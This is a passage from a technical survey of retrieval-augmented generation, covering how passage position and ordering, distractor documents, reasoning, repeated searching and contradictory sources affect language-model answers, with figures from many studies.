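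The curve also appeared with random passages as distractors. It became slightly flatter when Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random, so a small part of the advantage of first place may come from models treating earlier search results as more relevant. The shape also varies between models. Llama 2 7B did better only when the answer was near the end of the prompt, while the 13B and 70B versions did better when it was near either end. In *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best when the answer was near the end, and in long prompts they often did better with it in the middle than at the start.

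### Possible causes

Position matters partly because nearly all language models use causal attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. The first passage can therefore influence how the model processes everything after it, while the last can influence only the question and the answer. A model whose encoder reads the input in both directions should be less sensitive to position. Liu and colleagues found that the score of one such model, Flan-UL2, varied by only 1.9 points with the position of the relevant passage when the prompt was no longer than those in its training. With longer prompts, it too did worse when that passage was in the middle.

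Models probably favor passages at the end of the prompt because of their training. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023) point out in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models* that the most recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next word in web pages, books and code, so models learn to attend to them.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a second paper called *Lost in the Middle*, tested how training shapes the curve. They trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 words. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and the other was to recall only the last one to seven words. Models trained on the first task started recalling from the beginning of the list, and models trained on the second did best on the latest words. Two sizes of GPT-2 trained on both tasks showed the U-shaped accuracy curve. Llama 3.2 1B, the largest model in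 the study, still recalled nearly every word.

The whole-list task gives every word equal weight, so it does not by itself explain a preference for the beginning. Salvatore and colleagues found the same preference in a recurrent network, which also processes text from left to right, but not in T5, which has a two-way encoder. In GPT-2 they linked the preference to attention sinks, opening tokens that draw a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. To find them, they averaged the attention that token $k$ receives from itself and every later token:

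$$\alpha(k) = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}$$

Here $A_{i,k}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $k$, and $T$ is the length of the text. They then disrupted the attention layers in which the first token's average exceeded 0.8. The U-shape disappeared in both GPT-2 models trained on the two tasks, and recall worsened across the whole list. Performance when recalling only the last few words did not change significantly. These experiments show that mixed training demands can produce the curve, but not that they did so in commercial models, which train on ordinary text.

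*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a causal transformer, which predicts that the middle of the text has weak influence even before any training. This dip became relatively deeper over the first 100 training steps, and the paper calls the effect inevitable in deep models of this kind. But 100 steps are a tiny part of training, and recent models have much smaller gaps between positions than GPT-3.5-Turbo had, so full training can evidently offset much of the initial bias.

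### Position bias in current models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-passage test on newer models in four languages, with 500 questions in each. The figures are the differences in points between the best and worst of five positions, with reasoning turned off:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
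| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Scores at the best and worst positions would differ somewhat even if order had no effect. If a model answered a tenth of the 500 questions by coin toss each time, chance alone would create an average gap of about 1.6 points, so GPT-5.2's 2.1-point gap in English may be mostly noise. Most models still did better with the gold passage near the beginning or end than in the middle, which suggests a small position bias. The bias may be larger in real systems, because Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random, while real systems use search results, as Liu and colleagues did.

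Reasoning before answering reduced the bias further, making the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 more even across positions. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In about 25 of them, V3.2 without thinking failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in about 18 it did not cite the most relevant document. They conclude that thinking models are nearly immune to position bias, but this multi-document test covered only two models from one developer. Thinking also makes answers slower and more expensive.

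### Where to put the question

Models that handle a passage in the middle of the prompt well can still fail when the question is in the middle. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) placed a school arithmetic problem in the middle or at the end of about 8,000 tokens of other unanswered problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 100% of the problems at the end and 68% in the middle, while Kimi-K2.6 solved 98% at the end and 78% in the middle. Both models reasoned before answering. Each figure is based on 50 problems, and some errors may have occurred because it was unclear which problem to solve. When the problem was in the middle, adding a copy at the end brought all nine tested models to within 4 points of their scores with the problem only at the end.

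In a RAG prompt, the question should follow the passages. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested ten models with a gold passage and four BM25 distractors, and found that F1 was 15.1 points higher with the passages first. Causal attention may explain this, since a model that receives the question first has to process it without any information from the passages. Putting the question both before and after the passages is harmless but seldom useful. It raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's worst score from 45.6% to 100% in a test of looking up random codes, but Liu and colleagues found that it barely changed the results on Natural Questions.

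### Distractors also benefit from good positions

A position that gives a relevant passage more influence on the answer does the same for a distractor. Cuconasu and colleagues moved a hard distractor (one with a distracting effect above 0.8) through a list of weak distractors. Qwen 2.5 7B answered instead of abstaining 36% to 44% of the time when the hard distractor was at either end of the list, and 28% to 34% when it was in the middle.

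They then added a gold passage, for a total of five passages, and varied its position. Averaged over the gold passage in first, second and fourth place, accuracy was 79.9% with only weak distractors, 73.8% with a hard distractor in third place, and 72.5% with the hard distractor in fifth place, next to the question. Including the hard distractor therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and moving it from third to fifth place lowered it by only about 1 more.

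Cuconasu and colleagues also compared five orders on real search results for 1,500 questions. Two of these orders used position preferences measured in the controlled tests. One put the top-ranked passages where a gold passage had helped most, and the other put them where a distractor had done least harm. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B with embedding search:

| Order | 5 passages | 5, reranked | 10 passages | 10, reranked |
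|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best first | 68.0% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Best last | 69.0% | 71.3% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Shuffled | 68.4% | 71.0% | 68.9% | 71.4% |
| Best where gold helps most | 68.8% | 71.7% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| Best where distractors harm least | 67.5% | 70.8% | 68.4% | 70.3% |

Only one result, the 71.0% with ten passages and no reranker, differed significantly from shuffling. Cuconasu and colleagues made 56 such comparisons across models, retrievers and depths, and about three would be significant by chance at their significance level. Their explanation is that the effects cancel out, because hard distractors usually rank near the top, and an order that moves the top-ranked passages to good positions moves hard distractors there too.

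Best last still scored higher than best first in 12 of the 14 combinations of model, retriever and depth, by about 1 point on average. All the combinations used the same questions, so this evidence is weaker than the count suggests. Shuffling may also sometimes do harm. In their tests of ReFilter, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary RAG lost accuracy when they shuffled the passages instead of keeping them in ranked order.

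### Placing the best passages at both ends

Jin and colleagues tried to exploit the U-shaped curve by filling the prompt from the outside in. If the retriever ranks $k$ passages, the passage with rank $i$ goes to position

$$\text{Order}(d_i) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{i+1}{2} & \text{if } i \text{ is odd}\\[2mm] (k+1)-\dfrac{i}{2} & \text{if } i \text{ is even}\end{cases}$$

With five passages ranked from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), the prompt contains them in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. The best passage is first, the second-best is last and the worst is in the middle.

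Tests of reordering used Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Nemo 12B, with two retrievers and two question sets. Reordering gave a negligible gain over ranked order when there were few passages, but was consistently better when there were many.

This seems to contradict Cuconasu and colleagues, but they tested only 5 and 10 passages, and Jin and colleagues also found almost no gain at those sizes. One of the orders Cuconasu and colleagues tested was also very similar to Jin and colleagues' order, with the top two passages at the ends. For Qwen 2.5 7B and five passages, they put the best passages in the positions where the gold passage helps most, which gave the order 2, 5, 4, 3, 1.

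Reordering can have a larger effect in a longer list. With 40 passages, most positions are far from both ends, and the low-ranked passages that fill the middle are unlikely to contain either the answer or a strong distractor.

The choice of baseline may also explain some of the gain. Jin and colleagues compared reordering with best-first order, which was the weakest order in about half of the combinations that Cuconasu and colleagues tested. Simply moving a good passage next to the question might have helped as much. Neither study compared reordering with shuffling in a long list. Cao and colleagues found similar averages for three orders with up to 100 passages, but they did not try placing the best passages at both ends.

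### Sorting by attention

Peysakhovich and Lerer let the answering model determine the order. The model starts its reply, and the system adds up the attention that the first new token gives to each document. For document $i$, whose tokens form the set $S_i$, the total over all layers $\ell$ and attention heads $h$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{t \in S_i} A_t^{\ell,h}$$

The system sorts the documents so that those with the most attention come last, and it can repeat this several times before the model writes the full answer. A relevant document gets more attention than an irrelevant one in the same position, but an irrelevant document near the end can get more attention than a relevant one placed earlier, so repeated sorting moves the relevant document toward the end gradually. In a test with about 180 short biographies of fictional people, sorting more than doubled the accuracy of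 two weak models.

Each round requires another pass through the prompt. A cheaper approach is to measure how much attention each position gets regardless of content and correct for it. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes a 2024 method that moves a dummy text through every position to measure this, which takes one run of the model per position. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, estimated the bias from the prompt itself. They assumed that nearly all the documents were irrelevant, fitted a curve $\hat b(p)$ to the attention at each position $p$, and sorted once by $a_i - \hat b(p_i)$ or $a_i / \hat b(p_i)$. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments, which used prompts of about 28,000 tokens:

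| Method | Llama 2 7B 32K Instruct | YaRN Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort with correction | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The correction made no difference for the first model, because a single sort already placed the gold document almost at the end. For YaRN, which is strongly biased toward text near the end of the prompt, it closed 37% of the gap between one sort and five. Even that figure may be too high, since Tang and colleagues tuned the settings on the test questions. Repeated sorting may have benefits beyond removing position bias, or the fitted curve may have been a poor estimate of the bias.

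Attention sorting is of little use to most current systems. It needs access to attention weights, which hosted models don't normally provide, and newer models have less bias to correct. Both studies also used irrelevant biographies as distractors. Near-miss passages draw far more attention than unrelated text, so sorting would probably move some of them to the end along with the relevant ones.

### Images and charts

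Position may matter more when the retrieved evidence includes images. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) gave four models three pieces of evidence, one of which contained the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy was as follows:

| Evidence | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 50.8% | 45.1% | 46.8% |
| Charts | 73.3% | 70.6% | 81.3% |
| Text with images | 75.6% | 70.2% | 74.6% |

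With charts, the gap between GPT-4o's scores at its best and worst positions grew from 10.7 points with 3 items to 15.2 with 20. For Qwen2-VL-7B, it grew from 3.2 to 13.7. Some growth is automatic, because 20 positions give more chances for an unusually high or low score. The sizes of the gaps are also uncertain, because the paper's text and tables disagree on several of them. The paper's conclusion that mixing text and images intensifies the bias has weak support, since GPT-4o's gap was 5.4 points with mixed evidence and 5.7 with text alone.

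### Choosing an order

For up to ten passages, a reasonable default is to reverse the ranking, with the best passage last, just before the question. The expected gain over putting the best passage first is about 1 point, which is hard to confirm on a system's own questions. If switching between the two orders changes whether the answer is correct for 10% of questions, a 1-point difference becomes statistically significant only with about 3,800 questions. A fixed order also makes errors easier to diagnose than shuffling does, because the builder can reproduce the prompt that led to them.

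Testing is more worthwhile when the model is small, the prompt holds dozens of passages, the evidence includes images, or the users write in a language other than English. The builder can then compare three orders of the same passages, with the best ones first, last, or at both ends. With 500 questions and the same 10% disagreement, the margin of error is about 2.8 points, which is small enough to detect gaps as large as those for Qwen3-1.7B.

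The default of putting the best passage last may be wrong for a collection with contradictory documents, so it also needs testing there. In *MisleadQA*, false passages did far more harm before the gold passage than after it. If the gold passage ranked first and a false one second, the default would put the false passage before the gold one.

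## Reasoning and repeated searching at answer time

Even when the builder chooses and orders passages carefully, some prompts will contain near misses or false documents. Without retraining the answering model, the builder can have it reason about the passages or search again before it replies. Reasoning usually makes a model more resistant to bad passages, but far from immune. Further searches can correct a misleading first result if they return good evidence, but if they keep returning bad documents, the answers can be worse than with no documents at all.

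### Writing a note on each passage

*Chain-of-Note* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has the model write a short note on every passage before answering. If a passage answers the question, the model bases its reply on that passage. If a passage only gives useful context, the model combines it with its parametric knowledge. If the passages are irrelevant and the model doesn't know the answer, it replies "unknown". For the bridge question, a note on the 1887 passage might read "gives the date of the first bridge, not the second", which puts the mismatch into the text before the model writes a year. Unlike S2A, this method keeps every passage in the prompt, so a mistaken note doesn't remove the gold passage.

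With GPT-4 and no extra training, these were the shares of correct answers:

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 54.0% | 74.2% | 56.2% |
| Passages | 61.8% | 70.6% | 56.8% |
| Passages and step-by-step reasoning | 63.6% | 71.2% | 58.4% |
| Passages and notes | 63.8% | 74.6% | 58.8% |

Notes raised the average by 2.6 points over ordinary RAG, and general step-by-step reasoning gave half of that gain. The notes clearly beat such reasoning only on TriviaQA, where retrieval had lowered GPT-4's score by 3.6 points and the notes restored it to about its level without passages. The notes seem to have helped more by undoing the harm from retrieval than by helping the model use good passages.

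Yu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on notes that GPT-4 wrote for 10,000 questions. Compared with ordinary training on the same questions, this added 2.0 points with normal search results and 7.9 points with noisy ones. Writing a note on every passage makes each reply slower and more expensive.

### Answering from each passage separately

A model that writes notes still reads all the passages together, so a false one can affect how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes a method that prevents this by dividing the passages into groups, having the model answer from each group alone, and combining the answers. One version extracts keywords from the answers and prompts the model again with the most frequent ones. The other combines the groups' predictions for each successive token. A false passage can corrupt only its own group's answer,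 so one can prove a limit on the damage from a given number of false passages.

Combining answers in this way works best when several passages contain the right answer. Suppose the model reads ten passages about the second bridge one at a time. Four lead to the answer 1931, one to 1932, one to 1887, and four to no answer. The most frequent answer, 1931, is correct. But in the five-passage archive, 1931 and 1932 would appear once each, so counting would not show which is right.

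Separating the passages also removes a protection against near misses. In tests by Wang and colleagues, true near misses often misled models when presented alone but rarely did so beside the gold passage. The method can also fail on questions that need facts from two passages, because the two may end up in different groups. It therefore suits collections in which independent documents repeat the same facts, which is seldom the case in a small archive.

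### Putting the passages inside the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before the answer, and ordinary RAG supplies the passages before that reasoning starts. In *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) instead placed the passages inside the reasoning, with an instruction on how to use them, and let the model continue from there, a method they call Passage Injection. Reasoning models can often find mistakes in their own reasoning, so they might examine a passage more critically if it appears there.

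These are average F1 scores on four question sets, with five BM25 passages per question. In the fourth column, only the instruction is inside the reasoning:

| Model | No passages | Ordinary RAG | Instruction in reasoning | Passages in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.4 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.9 | 36.3 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.5 | 40.6 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 30.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 43.8 |

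Passage Injection added between 1.2 and 7.9 points. For every model except Qwen3-32B, moving the instruction alone produced more than three quarters of the gain, so moving the passages contributed relatively little.

Two further tests used only bad passages. In the random noise test, each question came with three passages drawn at random. In the counterfactual noise test, each question came with a passage in which the correct answer had been replaced with something else of the same type. Passage Injection did better than ordinary RAG in almost all cases, with a larger difference for counterfactual noise. In one example, a passage stated that Northern Ireland is part of the United States. The model repeated this under ordinary RAG but corrected it when the passage was inside the reasoning.

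Models can do well on the counterfactual test by answering from memory, so a method that only made them rely less on passages would also score well. But when Tang and colleagues supplied only gold passages, the larger models did about as well with Passage Injection as without it, and Qwen3-8B did better with it, so the models evidently still used good passages. A system whose documents should override the model's memory still needs a separate test.

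The gains did not come from longer reasoning, since Qwen3-32B's average output on PopQA fell from 1,760 characters to 787. The method requires software that can write into the model's reasoning, so it is mainly an option for open models.

### Reasoning models under noise

Reasoning models can still lose a great deal of accuracy to bad documents. NoisyBench, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, has 2,766 examples from 11 datasets on retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Its seven models all reason before answering. These are plain averages of their scores on the three retrieval datasets (SealQA, MultiHop-RAG and MuSiQue):

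| Model | No noise | Random documents | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 | 77.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5 | 68.3 | 45.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.1 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 58.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 64.8 | 58.1 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.3 | 49.4 | 18.4 |

Distractors lowered the averages by 13 to 41 points. The two smallest models lost the most, and the reported drop of about 80% is for the last one, whose MuSiQue score fell from 60.0 to 8.1. DeepSeek-R1 was unusual in losing more to random documents, mainly because of a 29-point drop on MultiHop-RAG. The effect also varied between tasks outside retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.8 to 25.2 on a retail tool-use test, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. The origin of the retrieval distractors is unclear, because the main text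 describes them as generated by a language model and the appendix as taken from the original datasets.

Lee and colleagues argue that reasoning can amplify noise. The more a distractor resembled the question, the more the models wrote and the less accurate they were. This correlation doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, since a confusing passage could cause both.

Comparisons that vary the amount of reasoning are more informative. Cao and colleagues found that turning reasoning off made models less robust. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote search results to contain a false answer. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B adopted that answer 81.9% of the time, and the thinking version did so 63.1% of the time. However, *SealQA* (2025) found that giving GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series more computation for reasoning often left scores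 flat or lowered them. Some reasoning seems to help, but adding more does not reliably improve robustness.

A model may also mention the problem in its reasoning and still give the wrong answer. When the thinking version of Qwen3-30B adopted a false search result, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 49.9% of cases and the correct answer in 17.6%. Across the 14 models Yang and colleagues tested, very few replies warned the user.

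Lee and colleagues concluded that prompting did not make models robust on NoisyBench. With distractors, a prompt designed for finding evidence in long inputs changed the average score on the retrieval datasets by +1.1 points for Qwen3-4B, −1.3 for the 8B DeepSeek model and +4.4 for Qwen3-30B. Reinforcement learning that also rewarded models for identifying useful text raised the same averages by 3.2, 14.3 and 4.9 points, so the prompt worked almost as well as the training for the largest model. Three methods that automatically rewrote or reorganized the prompt helped little and sometimes discarded needed information.

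### How an error spreads from one search to the next

A search agent is a language model that writes its own search queries, reads the results, and then either answers or searches again. Suppose someone asks it who was mayor when a town's second bridge opened. The agent needs to find the year that bridge opened, but its first search returns a passage about the town's original bridge, which opened in 1887.

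In the bad case, the agent takes 1887 as the year and searches for the mayor in that year. It finds an accurate record but answers with the wrong name. The second result can't reveal the mistake, because it correctly answers the query. If the agent checks by searching for "bridge opened 1887", it gets the first-bridge passage again, which looks like confirmation.

In the good case, the agent responds to the word "first" by searching for "second bridge opening after 1887". This search retrieves the gold passage, and the agent replaces 1887 with 1931 and looks up the mayor for that year. The first result was equally misleading in both cases, but here it led to a better query.

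*Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the first kind. An agent had to find a compound's identification number in a chemical database, and one document gave the number 325.8. The agent recognized this as a molecular weight, searched for a compound with that weight, and returned the identification number of the wrong compound. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports another case, in which a system looked for NBC at a step where it needed CBS. It repeated the same useless search four times and then made up an answer.

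Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, measured how often later searches repair the damage. They ran Qwen2.5 7B on 300 HotpotQA questions with up to eight steps each, and changed only what its searches returned:

| Search results | F1 |
|---|---|
| Normal | 44.8 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Near misses every time | 9.5 |
| Paragraphs from the wrong pages every time | 4.7 |
| A near miss first, then normal results | 39.1 |

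The share of the loss that good later results recovered was

$$\frac{39.1 - 9.5}{44.8 - 9.5} = 0.84$$

A bad first result did limited harm if later searches worked, but the agent did much worse than it did with no evidence when every search returned near misses.

False conclusions probably explain only part of the lowest scores. Many runs may have ended without an answer, or with a verdict that the evidence was insufficient, and both count as errors. GPT-4o scored 52.7 with no evidence and 2.8 with paragraphs from the wrong pages. Qwen2.5 7B fell to 11.0% on a fact-checking test with only a few possible verdicts, well below what guessing would achieve.

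The same study reports that corrupting only the first result accounted for a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5 7B's performance, but not to GPT-4o's. This is hard to reconcile with the 84% recovery. The two analyses measured success differently, so it is unclear how often a bad first result decides the outcome.

### Search agents with unreliable results

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, replaced the search engine with a model that wrote one document per query. They could then set the share of documents that were relevant, true or from a trustworthy-looking source. They tested 12 systems on 400 questions, with up to 100 searches each. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over tests that degraded one of the three properties at a time:

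| System | All documents good | Half degraded | All degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 71% | 63% | 41% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 81% | 76% | 43% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 63% | 51% | 27% |
| Search-R1 (7B) | 80% | 65% | 35% |

With half the documents degraded, the systems kept most of their accuracy. These averages understate the effect of false documents because they include accurate documents that only look untrustworthy. High effort did worse than medium effort even with good documents, partly because those runs often reached the search limit. When every document was irrelevant, Search-R1's rate of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. The low-effort GPT-5 models mostly abstained instead, and the high-effort ones mostly searched until they had to stop.

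In this test, the true documents agreed with each other and the false ones generally did not, so agents could find the consistent answer by searching several times. They may not have this advantage on the web. In *Lazy Grounding*, an agent's accuracy was 49.5% when ten added documents all gave the same misleading answer and 73.0% when they gave different ones.

Yang and colleagues ran a harder test still, in which the false answer appeared throughout the search results and another search could not correct it. The test had 418 questions, each with a plausible false answer, such as a former chancellor in place of the current one. On average, the 14 models adopted the false answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer without searching. Following a search result is often reasonable for facts that change, but even for facts that never change, the models adopted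 the false answer more than half the time on questions they could answer without searching. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, tested on a smaller set, adopted it about half the time.

Agents may not trust their own searches more than text supplied in the prompt. Six of the models adopted the false content 75.4% of the time when it came from a search and 82.7% of the time when it was in the prompt as context. In NoisyBench, adding tools improved scores without noise, but with noise it lowered them below the plain model's. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to both excessive trust in tools and further searches based on contaminated text. The adoption rates make the second explanation look more likely for search.

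True documents can also mislead agents. *Lazy Grounding* added documents that correctly answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop, 17.3 points, was for Tongyi DeepResearch, which opened at least one added document in 74 of 100 runs. On the same questions, Gemini 3 Flash opened one in only 2 runs and lost 3.3 points. On another benchmark, Gemini gained 9.3 points, apparently because it sometimes used the added facts as clues.

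### Helping an agent recover

An agent can correct an error only if it receives the right passage. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) put a model's own earlier wrong answer into the conversation and then supplied passages containing the right one. The wrong answer, stated confidently, lowered accuracy by at most 2 points for three of the four models, but by 16.1 points for Nemotron 3 Nano.

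The agents struggled more with searching. Even when the gold page came first in the results, shown with a title and short preview, they opened a page containing the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with a neutral passage. These figures come from about 25 questions per model, but the effects are large. A builder could therefore try returning the best-matching passage from each page instead of a preview.

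Nemotron also had trouble ending its searches. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the start, searched until its limit of 20 rounds, and returned no answer even when asked for one. Without search tools, it answered correctly 89% of the time from the same passages. Copying the collected passages into a new prompt and asking for the answer there may help such a model.

Prompts that ask for more checking help a little. In tests by Yang and colleagues, telling models to verify conflicting results with more searches lowered adoption of false answers from 75.4% to 70.0% without reducing accuracy on correct results. Telling models to compare results with their own knowledge lowered adoption to 67.6%, but accuracy on correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. In *Lazy Grounding*, asking GPT-5 mini to check each document against the question's exact conditions cut adoption from 20.7%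 to 14.3%. Accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, so the model probably made other errors in place of many of those it avoided.

Planning one step at a time does not guarantee better recovery either. When *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) limited each search to one result, Gemini 3 Flash lost 19.0 points with step-by-step planning and 6.5 when it planned all its steps in advance.

Agents recover from failed searches more often when feedback is more specific. *SearchAuditor* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to find the step where a search went wrong, and restarted the agent from there. When both kinds of feedback were given at the same step, recovery was 11.7 points higher with a specific correction than with a general hint for one agent, and 5.7 points higher for another. The study selected runs already known to have failed. A deployed system would have to audit correct runs too, and could change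 some correct answers to wrong ones.

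## Answering when the documents contradict one another

If one retrieved passage dates a bridge to 1931 and another dates it to 1932, the answering model has to choose a year, give both or decline to answer. The right response depends on why the passages disagree, because choosing one year would hide a real dispute, while giving both would present a simple error as an open question.

### Kinds of disagreement

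Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, sorted disagreements by the response they call for. This table follows their scheme and uses examples from their data:

| Why the documents differ | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| One document is wrong | One page says season 5 of *Prison Break* came out on April 4, 2017, and another says May 30, the day it ended | Give April 4 and leave out the error |
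| One document is out of date | Pages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Give the latest count |
| Two things share a name | "CI" in police work can mean confidential informant or circle inspector | Give both and explain which is which |
| Experts disagree | Some sources recommend fasting for people with diabetes, and others advise against it | Describe both positions neutrally |
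| A near miss only seems to conflict | The Titanic set sail on April 10, 1912, and anchored off Ireland on April 11 | Give April 10 and mention no dispute |

Short extracts make these kinds of contradiction hard to tell apart. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Google's search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, the dates referred to different events, such as the start of a division or the release of a car. Cutting documents into very short passages, or dropping their dates and titles, can therefore create contradictions that the documents don't contain.

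### Which passage wins

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested which passages models follow. They collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with web pages on each side. They then gave a model one passage for each answer, in both orders. If $O$ is the set of opposing passages, $s(p)$ the answer that passage $p$ supports, and $f$ the model's answer, the win rate of $p$ is

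$$\text{WR}(p) = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{p' \in O} \mathbf{1}\big[f(p,p',q) = s(p)\big]$$

averaged over the two orders. A passage that meets five opponents in both orders and prevails in seven of the ten runs has a win rate of 0.7.

Passages worded more like the question had higher win rates with every model except GPT-4. Opening a passage with a sentence saying it was about the question raised its win rate substantially, as did adding a sentence that made its position obvious. Adding scientific references or making other stylistic changes that people find persuasive had little effect or lowered the win rate. These models date from 2023, but retrievers also rank pages worded like the question higher, so those pages are more likely to reach the prompt.

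Later work found that repetition matters too. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people and things, so that the models could not answer from memory. The tables differed in one value, and each named an invented source. Most models favored government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The researchers then set one government table against a claim from social media, presented in three ways:

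| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |

Repeating the table made every model favor social media, even when both copies came from the same user. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect. The models had to choose between two answers without reasoning first, so repetition may have less effect in ordinary use. In a version that added a "Can't be answered" option, eight of the 13 models still gave that option a probability below 10%, although nothing in the prompt showed which answer was right.

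Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a similar effect with real web pages. On 200 questions, four models received up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer. They changed that answer for 63% to 68% of questions when the documents were distinct, and for 70% to 77% when they were paraphrases of a single document. Some of the difference may be because the paraphrases stated the claim more clearly than the original page. Repetition had less influence when the prompt already contained a document on each side. Llama 3.1 70B then responded more to distinct documents, although smaller models still sometimes responded more to paraphrases.

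Repeating a document seems to matter little when the documents don't contradict one another. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) found that giving a model up to five copies of one document rarely changed whether its answer was correct.

Document order mattered a great deal in *MisleadQA*, but in Naphade's test, Llama 3.1 70B was only 3.5 points more likely to keep its initial answer when the supporting document came first.

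Attributing an answer to an authority can change a model's answer, even without supporting text. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told models what another source had supposedly answered. Models that had chosen the right option switched to the wrong one 41.1% of the time when the prompt attributed the wrong option to an expert, and 12.5% of the time when the prompt attributed it to a majority. The prompts gave these claims without supporting text, so retrieved documents may have a different effect.

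A model's own account of its choice is unreliable. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would change its decision most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one for only 26% of questions.

### Counting sources instead of passages

Suppose a guidebook misprinted the second bridge's opening year as 1932, and three websites copied it. A search returns all three, along with two independent records from the time:

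| Passage | Year | Origin of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Tourist website | 1932 | Guidebook |
| School website | 1932 | Guidebook |
| Travel blog | 1932 | Guidebook |
| Council minutes | 1931 | The council's own record |
| Newspaper report | 1931 | A reporter at the opening |

Two sources support 1931 and only one supports 1932. Although three of the five passages give 1932, all three copy the same guidebook, so they add no evidence beyond it.

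The choice of count also changes how confident the system should be. Assume that only these two years are possible, that they are equally likely beforehand, and that each independent source is right with probability $r$. If $n_{1931}$ and $n_{1932}$ are the counts, the odds in favor of 1931 are

$$\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{n_{1931}-n_{1932}}$$

With $r = 0.8$, treating all five passages as independent gives odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance, that 1931 is right. Counting sources instead of passages gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

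It is hard to tell which passages share a source. Links, near-identical sentences and shared misprints are clues, but a paraphrase removes most of them. Schuster and colleagues also warn against removing duplicates without regard to source, since two independent sources that agree should count twice. Even a correct count gives a first-hand record and a later guess equal weight, so the builder may also need to weight some sources more heavily.

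### Telling the model to look for a conflict

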